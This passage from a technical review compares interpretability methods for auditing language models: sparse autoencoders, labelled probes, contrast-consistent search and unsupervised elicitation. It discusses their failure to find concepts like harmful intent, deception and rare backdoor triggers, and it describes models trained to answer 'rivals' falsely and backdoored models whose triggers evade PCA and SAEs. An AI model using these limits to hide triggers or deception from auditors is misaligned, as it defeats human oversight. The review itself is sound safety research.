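The term $w \cdot e$ is the part of the reading that the SAE loses. SAE training minimises the total error and gives no special weight to harmful intent or any other concept. If a concept accounts for very little of the variation in the activations, the SAE can lose most of it while barely increasing the total error.

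The concept may also be split across latents, as the chess pieces were. If 200 latents each contribute a little to the reading, a probe restricted to 16 of them captures only some of it. Consistent with this, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes improved when given more latents, and when built on SAEs with more latents active at once.

SAE training can also cause *feature absorption*, where a latent fails to activate on some examples of its concept. For example, the direction of a dog latent can include whatever all animals have in common, so the SAE avoids a penalty by leaving the animal latent off whenever the dog latent is on. The "animal" latent then detects every animal except dogs. In Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, absorption got worse as SAEs grew, except in a newer design called the Matryoshka SAE. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs,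 including this one, the newer designs were not significantly better for probing.

An SAE's latents can't contain more information about a concept than the activation they come from, but a probe trained on only 20 examples can't use all of that information. In principle, the SAE could therefore make up for what it discards by making the rest easier for the probe to use. The tests with scarce labels checked for this benefit and didn't find it.

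Researchers disagree about how much these poor results should count against SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind study that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe. Marks thought the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been fine, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept.

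Alternatively, the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, and the probe might combine many weaker features into a direction that matches the human definition. An SAE could then describe the model correctly and still score worse than the probe, and we couldn't tell it from a bad SAE by scoring it against human labels. Smith and colleagues leave both explanations open. Either way, the probe is the better tool for someone who just wants to catch harmful prompts.

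### What can go wrong with a labelled probe

To fit a probe, an analyst must already suspect that the network represents a concept and have examples of that concept. Even then, the probe may detect something else that correlates with the label.

One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single latent separated them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The DeepMind team found through SAE latents that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and cleaned up the data before comparing methods.

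SAEs made these mistakes easy to spot because analysts could look up what the latents respond to. Checking what activates an ordinary probe can also work, as in the punctuation example. But a probe like that has only one direction, so an analyst may miss a weaker correlate, while an SAE can provide several candidates separately.

Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25% of them. (An earlier check with native English speakers found 13%.) Scored against the majority's verdicts, a logistic regression trained on the official labels and a single latent for ungrammatical text were about equally accurate overall, but the latent was clearly better on the disputed sentences. A probe with thousands of adjustable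 weights can learn the mistakes in its labels, whereas a latent's direction is fixed before any labels are used.

A *control task* checks whether a probe is learning things that the model doesn't represent. The researcher gives every word a random label, the same one each time the word occurs, and trains a second probe of the same design to predict it. Because the labels are random, the model shouldn't represent them, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If a probe for nouns is 95% accurate and its control is 90% accurate, the noun probe's accuracy is little evidence that the model represents nouns. It would be much stronger evidence if the control were only 55% accurate. The comparison with untrained Othello networks served a related purpose.

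A control task wouldn't have revealed the problem with the full stops. The activations do contain information about punctuation, so the probe would have scored far higher on the real task than on the control task. To detect a correlate, an analyst needs examples that have either the concept or the correlate but not both, such as ChatGPT texts that end with a space.

Sometimes an analyst can't get such examples, and Marks thinks interpretability is more useful in those cases than for finding concepts nobody expected. For example, one classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. Marks and colleagues read the descriptions of the latents the classifier used and switched off those related to gender, which didn't require labelled data that separated gender from profession. Another researcher later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies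 also works well, so this task didn't need an SAE. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

Some people accept a less accurate detector because they can inspect it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) monitored two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, on multi-step tasks. Before each step, a probe predicted whether the model needed to call an external tool, such as a database search. A probe on the raw activations predicted this better than one on SAE latents, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the SAE version because a reviewer can see which latents caused a warning.

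That benefit depends on accurate descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who relied on that description would misunderstand what the latent detects. Tatsat and Shater also tested the latents by setting them to zero and running the probe again. This shows that the warning depends on those latents, but it doesn't test whether the model's own decision to use a tool depends on them.

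### When the concept is the answer

In every comparison so far, the researchers supplied the concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), the first version of a position paper, argues that this explains the poor results. People have many good ways to detect a concept they can name, including asking a language model, but far fewer tools for listing concepts that nobody has named yet.

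Their main evidence is a study by Movva and others, who looked for concepts that predict clicks on headlines or the party of a congressional speaker. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one list of numbers, and selected the latents that best predicted the outcome. A language model then described each latent, and each description became a hypothesis. The latents covered topics such as protests and economic inequality in the headlines, and complaints about inaction by Congress in the speeches.

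Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including topic models and asking a language model directly, and that human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. The most informative comparison applies the same procedure to the raw embeddings. The embeddings contain at least as much information as the latents, so the SAE's advantage must come from breaking that information into pieces that are easier to describe.

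But this study did use labels. The researchers needed to know how many people clicked on each headline and which party each speaker belonged to, and they used those outcomes to choose which of the many latents to examine. They didn't have to label the concepts, which saved them considerable work. An analyst who wonders whether a model contains anything unexpected may have no outcome to predict.

Peng and colleagues' other example needs no outcome labels. A language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Researchers used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs, and found a "rabbit" latent that was active before the second line began. They then intervened on the model and confirmed that it had planned the rhyme. Unlike the headline study, this study shows that the model used the concept, but the researchers still chose which behaviour to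 examine.

A poor detector can still be good enough for discovery. Suppose 1,000 out of 20,000 headlines have some property that nobody has thought of, and 65% of those 1,000 get more clicks than the median headline. A latent that fires on 300 of the 1,000 and on nothing else has a recall of only 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46. But if about 65% of the 300 beat the median, that is about five standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, which would stand out even among thousands of latents. Once the researcher has a description of the property, they can stop using the latent and label the headlines properly, which would also expose a false lead.

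Nothing in the list of latents, however, shows that one is missing. Only tests on known concepts let someone check what was left out. AxBench doesn't help, because its concepts came from the SAE's own list. Kantamneni and colleagues used datasets that didn't come from such a list. Their SAEs had excellent latents for Italy and for the English words "living room". For grammaticality, the best latent they found reached only 0.76. For headlines published during Barack Obama's presidency, the best one reached 0.78 but seemed to respond to strings of numbers. The DeepMind team didn't find what it needed for harmful intent, even after extra training.

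A few examples can't establish how often SAEs miss concepts, and the model may not always use the human concept in question. Still, SAEs seem to do best on specific words and topics, and there's no obvious reason why they would do better on abstract concepts just because nobody has thought of them yet. Peng and colleagues' distinction is therefore a good reason to use SAEs to generate leads, but not to treat the list of latents as complete. An auditor who finds no latent for deception has learned very little about whether the model represents it.

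## Can unlabelled activations single out one chosen concept, such as truth?

Sometimes an analyst knows which concept to look for but can't label any examples of it. Truth is the standard case. If a model can answer questions that its developers can't, nobody can mark those answers right or wrong, and a probe trained on human labels may detect what people believe instead of what is true. Some researchers have therefore tried to identify truth by its logical properties.

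### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The analyst starts with a list of yes-no questions and writes each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts for "Are cats mammals?" is true, and the analyst doesn't need to know which. Running the model on both gives a pair of activations, $\phi^+$ for "Yes" and $\phi^-$ for "No".

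The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, the analyst subtracts the average "Yes" activation $\mu^+$ from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No":

$$\tilde\phi^+ = \phi^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi^- = \phi^- - \mu^-$$

A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability $p$ that the text is true, using the same formula as logistic regression. Training starts from a random direction and adjusts it to minimise the average, over all questions, of

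$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 \;+\; \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything. The second term, the confidence loss, discourages this because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. To answer a new question, the analyst averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

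This loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test data and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also sketch a way to choose between the readings without labels, using statements joined by "and".

On ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense reasoning, CCS gave the right answer 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. Asking the models directly was right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that split their answers evenly between the two options. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%.

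In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of the adjusted answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that case, at least, the answers CCS read from the activations were more accurate than the model's output.

It is doubtful how much of this success comes from the logic of truth. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, pointed out that principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences $\tilde\phi^+ - \tilde\phi^-$ achieves 97% of the accuracy of CCS without using the loss at all. If $a$ and $b$ are the readings of the two texts along some direction, both with an average of zero, then the variance that PCA maximises is

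$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = E[a^2] + E[b^2] - 2E[ab]$$

The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when the two readings have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore selects for much the same properties as CCS, and both methods depend on the pairs to distinguish truth from other features.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

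Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss has no preference for truth. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The loss is then

$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

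which is the lowest possible value. They also proved that imperfect probes have equally good rivals. With a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike, you can replace $p$ with $1-p$ on any questions you like without changing the loss, so for every possible list of answers there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss.

CCS may not find such a property in practice, because a linear probe can only use what the model represents, and a model is unlikely to represent whether the number of letters is even. Still, the proofs show that something other than the loss must favour truth, and Farquhar and colleagues tested what that might be.

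In one experiment, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, received film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" and then either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of the unlabelled methods on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA had sorted the texts by the random word. The results of CCS varied with its random starting direction, and a substantial number of runs identified the random word 100% of the time. A labelled probe still worked well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

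The next test used opinions, which are more common in real datasets than randomly inserted words like "banana". The prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the methods found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because a feature for whether the last word matched the word attributed to Alice would give the same result.

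The wording of the prompt mattered even without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did better when the prompt introduced careful answers by a "Professor Smith", though a detector of what the model knows shouldn't depend on such wording.

Collin Burns has argued that only a few features in a model will look like truth, so an analyst could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly self-consistent. I think they're right, although nobody has counted how many such features a model has or measured how prominent they are.

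### Attempts to repair the method

"Banana" can mislead CCS even though the word appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of "the label is positive" and "the extra word is Banana" holds. This combination holds for exactly one text in each pair, and the random word determines which one, so it satisfies both terms of the loss.

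Their remedy is to average the two activations of each pair, group the averages into clusters, and subtract the mean separately within each cluster. Truth should cancel out of the averages, so the clusters reflect other things, such as the extra word. Within the Banana cluster, the troublesome combination has the same value in every "positive" text, and subtracting the mean removes it. On the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, they obtained these accuracies:

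| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with clusters | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA with clusters | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Labelled probe | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions generally did less harm than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. But clustering didn't make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a set of tricky factual claims, CCS scored about 0.66 with an ordinary prompt and 0.76 with the professor prompt, with or without clusters. The labelled probe scored 0.81 either way.

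Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. Removing the consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation, left accuracy on Amazon reviews almost unchanged (94%, compared with 93% for the full loss), but removing the confidence loss reduced it to 67%. The confidence loss mattered because it pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, which would explain why CCS follows whatever is most prominent.

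They therefore drop the two terms that reward size from the variance formula above and look for directions that maximise $-2E[ab]$ alone. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random start. Solving it gives a ranked list of directions with a score for each. If one score is much higher than the rest, the pairs differ in one main way, but several high scores are a warning that they differ in more than one.

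The warning was useful on COPA, a dataset about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Ordinary CCS did little better than guessing there. Two directions had high scores. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values and worked out that the first direction tracked sentiment. For example, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS runs, but confirming that it tracked truth required labels.

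CCS may also depend on labels indirectly, because an analyst needs them to check that each answer is correct equally often. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets in this way, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the method can fail to find truth when the data is unbalanced. Suppose a model represents truth as +1 and falsehood as −1, and "Yes" is correct for a share $q$ of the questions. After normalisation, the variance of truth among the "Yes" texts is $4q(1-q)$. This is 1 when $q$ is one half but only 0.04 when $q$ is 99%, so almost any other feature is then more prominent.

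### Letting the model label the examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistent labels instead of a consistent direction. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), gives a set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum is high if the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the other examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, marking everything "true" would score well.

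The search starts with a handful of random labels. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and usually rejects it if the score falls. These rejections become more likely as the search goes on.

The results were much better than those of CCS. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models on these labels, and the models matched ones fine-tuned on the correct labels, both on TruthfulQA and on judging solutions to school mathematics problems. When guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, the method was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. The method shows what the model can work out, but it doesn't show where the model represents it, because it doesn't yield a direction in the activations.

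Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They asked the model to pick the better of two poems without telling it that "better" meant the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model did not already associate a poem's quality with the sun.

Coherence alone does not identify the truth, since a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the model's original training supplies the missing supervision, because false but coherent systems mostly contradict the training data and so start with a low score. This plausibly explains why the method works on school mathematics. It also means that the method favours whatever the training data make most natural, which may not be the truth.

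Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this on several methods, including CCS, PCA and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

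They also used a dataset of politicians' claims with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When they asked about political leaning in the prompt, every method tracked it. When they asked whether the claim was correct, all but one type of method still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. I find this more worrying than the banana result because the researchers hadn't inserted the distraction and had asked explicitly for what they wanted.

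Another task was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as an auditor might expect in practice. No method trained on those unlabelled examples had an AUROC above 0.75. Labels from an easy, unrelated task can help a method single out truth. A probe trained with labels to judge which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the malicious-command task with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

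Labels can't single out a concept if they fit another one equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that answer an "ally" truthfully and a "rival" falsely. In conversations with allies, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give. A labelled truth probe trained only on these conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. Training on labelled examples from both kinds of conversation raised the AUROC to 1.000.

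Picking out one concept needn't take many labels. If an unlabelled method returns 1,000 candidate directions and each labelled example rules out half of those remaining, ten examples are enough to settle on one. But, as with the ChatGPT texts and their full stops, this works only if the candidates classify those examples differently. Separating truth from expert opinion therefore requires questions on which the experts are wrong, which are the hardest to label.

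### Two sets of features for the same data

The difficulty of singling out truth is part of a more general problem. *Independent component analysis* tries to recover hidden variables from mixed data, such as separate voices from recordings of a crowded room. It assumes only that the variables are statistically independent.

Suppose a model represents two independent properties of a text, formality $s_1$ and optimism $s_2$, along perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables and directions by rotating both pairs by 45 degrees:

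$$u_1 = \tfrac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}, \quad u_2 = \tfrac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v_1 = \tfrac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt2}, \quad v_2 = \tfrac{w_2-w_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Multiplying out shows that both descriptions give the same activation for every text:

$$u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 = s_1w_1 + s_2w_2$$

A text with formality 3 and optimism 1 has $u_1 \approx 2.83$ and $u_2 \approx -1.41$, and either pair of numbers is enough to rebuild its activation exactly. Requiring the variables to be independent doesn't rule out either pair. The joint density of $s_1$ and $s_2$ depends only on $s_1^2+s_2^2$, which equals $u_1^2+u_2^2$, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normal. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the model represents formality and optimism or two blends of them.

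If the mixing is linear, as here, the ambiguity disappears when at most one of the variables is normally distributed. But Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, infinitely many sets of independent variables fit the same data.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2019 about *disentanglement*, the attempt to train a network whose internal variables each correspond to one real factor. Given two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to turn them into new variables that each depend on all the factors but have exactly the same joint distribution. One way is to stretch and squeeze each factor until it follows a normal distribution, rotate as above, and undo the stretching. Nobody can tell the new variables from the originals using unlabelled data alone, however much of it they have.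 Farquhar and colleagues describe their finding about CCS as analogous.

These theorems apply when the data don't determine the answer, whereas the cryptographic limits on finding backdoors apply when an answer exists but may take too much computation to find. Unlabelled discovery can still work, but only with an assumption from outside the data. CCS in effect relies on truth being the most prominent difference within each pair, and sparse autoencoders rely on few features being active at once.

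### What sparsity adds

Sparsity removes the ambiguity. Suppose that formality and optimism are each exactly zero in 90% of texts, independently of each other. Then 81% of texts have neither, 18% have exactly one, and 1% have both. In the original description, a text has 0.2 nonzero numbers on average. In the rotated one, almost any text with either property has two, so the average is 0.38. The sum of absolute values is also smaller on average in the original description, because a text with formality $t$ and no optimism has a sum of $t$ there and $1.41t$ in the rotated one. An analyst can therefore recover the right directions without labels by choosing the sparser description.

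Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved in 2006 that a similar argument works even with more features than dimensions. If no more than $k$ features are ever active at once, the directions are unique, apart from their order and scale, under three conditions:

- Any $2k$ of the directions are linearly independent. Otherwise, two different sets of $k$ features could produce the same activation.
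- The data contain several varied examples of every possible combination of $k$ features.
- The weighted sum reproduces each activation exactly, with no noise.

Language models don't come close to meeting the last two conditions. With 131,000 features and ten active at a time, there are more than $10^{44}$ combinations, and an SAE's reconstructions always have some error. The directions might still be unique, since the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

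Even when there is a unique answer, an SAE may not find it. Training improves a random starting point in small steps and can settle on a poor solution, and the sparsity penalty makes errors such as the absorbed "animal" latent more likely. The usual scores don't reliably detect these failures. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

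The features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights as well as on the data and method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets these weights. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. SAEs with the sparsity penalty described earlier were more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations.

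*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the disagreement is less damaging than the 30% figure implies. The latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. As a group, though, they cover similar low-dimensional subspaces across seeds. Each seed divides these subspaces differently, as in the rotation example, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. An auditor can more safely interpret the stable latents, but an important rare concept could easily be among the unstable ones.

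Different kinds of SAE also make different assumptions about the shape of a concept. In the standard design, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so no single latent can pick out a concept whose examples are surrounded by other texts in activation space. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that SAEs miss concepts that don't fit their assumptions, and that changing the design can reveal new concepts or hide ones that were visible before. They built an SAE for concepts that differ in their number of dimensions or that a flat boundary can't separate, and it found some that other designs had missed.

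Truth may need more than one dimension. When Schouten and Bloem applied their method to statements about cities, with and without the word "not", they found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2. One separated true statements from false ones, another showed whether the statement would be true without the "not", and the third showed whether the "not" was there. Any two of these properties determine the remaining one, but a linear probe couldn't recover truth from the last two alone, as with a disc's colour in Othello.

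## What becomes of a feature that the tool's data rarely or never activates?

An SAE needs no labels, but it learns only from the activations it is trained on. A feature that is common in the training text will usually get a latent. A rare feature may not, and one that never appears gives the SAE nothing to learn from.

### Why common features come first

The training loss is an average over inputs, so it gives little weight to anything that seldom happens. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what follows from this in a simplified model, where features are perpendicular and each latent serves only one of them. If feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and the SAE devotes $n_i$ latents to it, the average loss is

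$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is what feature $i$ adds to the loss on an input where it is active. Suppose every feature is either off or has strength 1. Without a latent, the SAE misses the feature completely, which costs 1 each time. With a latent, it reconstructs the feature perfectly and pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

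and an SAE with $N$ latents does best by giving one to each of the $N$ commonest features.

For example, let $\lambda$ be 0.1, and suppose that a weather feature is active on one token in 100, a chemical element feature on one in 10,000, and a backdoor feature on one in 10 million. Latents for them would lower the average loss by 0.009, 0.00009 and 0.00000009 respectively. An SAE with two latents would use them for the weather and the element. A third latent might not represent the backdoor either. If splitting the weather latent into rain and sunshine lowered the loss on weather tokens by only 0.001, the average loss would fall by 0.00001, over a hundred times the reduction from a backdoor latent.

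When $p_i$ is zero, the saving is also zero, so training never moves a latent towards the feature, no matter how large the SAE is or how long it trains on the same kind of text.

The missing backdoor latent changes the overall loss by less than one part in ten million, so nobody would notice its absence from the loss. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a related problem with the usual scores, which level off after fairly little training data even though the learned features keep becoming more reproducible with more data. So an SAE can score well long before its set of features has stabilized.

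### Which concepts get a latent

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked how complete their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They also took 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" latents, meaning those that fired at least once in the ten-million-token sample. The largest SAE had about 12 million alive latents out of 34 million, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE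 with about a billion alive latents.

The 60% may be an underestimate. To check whether a concept had a latent, the researchers took the five most active latents on a short prompt naming the concept, had Claude describe them, and asked a person whether any description singled the concept out. A latent that Claude described poorly would have counted as missing. Because the SAEs' training text was very similar to the model's own, the frequency result doesn't distinguish concepts that were rare for the SAEs from those that were rare for the model.

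The count of alive latents has a similar weakness. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of the roughly 22 million "dead" latents may therefore have been working detectors for very rare features.

Which latents seem dead also depends on the text the analyst chooses. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens of web text. About 15% of the latents never fired, compared with only about 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. So a rare feature can be missed both when the SAE trains and when someone looks for examples that explain the SAE's latents.

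Rare concepts can also be hard to find in image data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a latent matching "purple underparts" in photographs of birds. None of the four images retrieved for the best-matching latent showed a bird with purple underparts, which the paper attributes to the small number of such birds in the data.

Larger SAEs should reach rarer features, but perhaps not as quickly as the one-in-$N$ rule implies. Some features may have more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call these *feature manifolds*. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of latents each covered a shorter arc. They then simulated an SAE where the most common feature could take up many latents in this way and all the others were either on or off. With 100 million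 latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the most common one.

Their general result depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th commonest feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

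With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find about five times as many features. Both values are plausible. The first is close to what Michaud and colleagues estimated from how often latents fire in SAEs for Gemma, and the second comes from SAEs trained on hollow spheres.

However, when the artificial features could also vary in strength, which is more realistic, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension and then stopped improving. The Gemma SAE they examined also had few near-duplicate latents, though you'd expect many if it were covering a manifold piece by piece. They leave the question open, but this evidence suggests manifolds aren't the main reason for missing features.

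### Changing the data

If frequency matters this much, training an SAE on different text should change which features it finds. Researchers tested this in 2024 with two SAEs for the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from web text and the other from conversations with chatbots.

The researchers tried to rebuild the model's *refusal direction*, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, from a small number of latents. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to harmful subjects, such as bombs and terrorists. The chat latent responded to the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. This is the result we would expect from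 the loss, because web pages often mention bombs but rarely contain requests for a chatbot to help build one.

The web-text SAE's weakness showed only mildly in the general scores. On chat data, it explained 75% of the variation in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat SAE. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, since an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. But the study used one small model and one SAE per dataset, so random starting weights could account for some of the differences.

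PCA also misses rare features, even though it has no latents to allocate. Zhong and Raghunathan gave their backdoored model 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones with similar wording, then added harmful prompts that contained the trigger. The leading components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were 10.

If two groups lie a fixed distance apart along some direction, and the triggered group makes up a share $q$ of the data, the variance this creates is proportional to $q(1-q)$. This product is 0.222 when a third of the prompts have the trigger, but 0.015 when 10 out of 636 do. The trigger's contribution falls by a factor of 14, while the difference between harmful and harmless prompts remains about as prominent as before. Even 10 in 636 is far more than an auditor could expect in ordinary traffic. Unlabelled detectors in AxBench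 performed worse in much the same way when their concepts became rare.

The obvious remedy is to add text in which the feature is common. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a search for features for biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE with 34 million latents had few relevant ones, and the most relevant concerned materials for making things like bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added artificial texts about bioweapons to the training data, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens. Another important latent was about dispersing viral particles. According to the same note, finding every feature in a layer might take more computation than training the language model.

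An analyst can also adapt an existing SAE. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used about 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a web corpus, then trained a general SAE further on the retrieved text. The specialised SAE's latents covered many more of the rare physics words than those of an SAE trained further on the whole corpus. In another test, they needed only five biographies to retrieve data for an SAE that helped remove gender from a classifier of professions.

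Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the loss so that rare inputs count for more. In place of the plain average, they minimised

$$\frac1t\,\log\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\ell_j}\right)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the ordinary SAE loss on input $j$ and $t$ controls how strongly the result tilts towards the worst inputs. Take ten inputs, nine with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 1. The plain average is 0.19. With $t = 10$, the tilted loss is 0.77, and almost all of it comes from the one bad input. The SAE then has a strong reason to spend a latent on whatever that input contains. The cost is that the latents become less specific. The tilted loss presumably also draws attention to garbled text and anything else the SAE reconstructs badly, and it still gives no weight to inputs that aren't in the data at all.

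Choosing a topic takes much less work than labelling examples, but an auditor has to suspect that the model has a feature for bioweapons before collecting texts about them. A backdoor trigger can be an arbitrary string with no topic, so the auditor wouldn't know which texts to oversample.

### Searching stored activations instead
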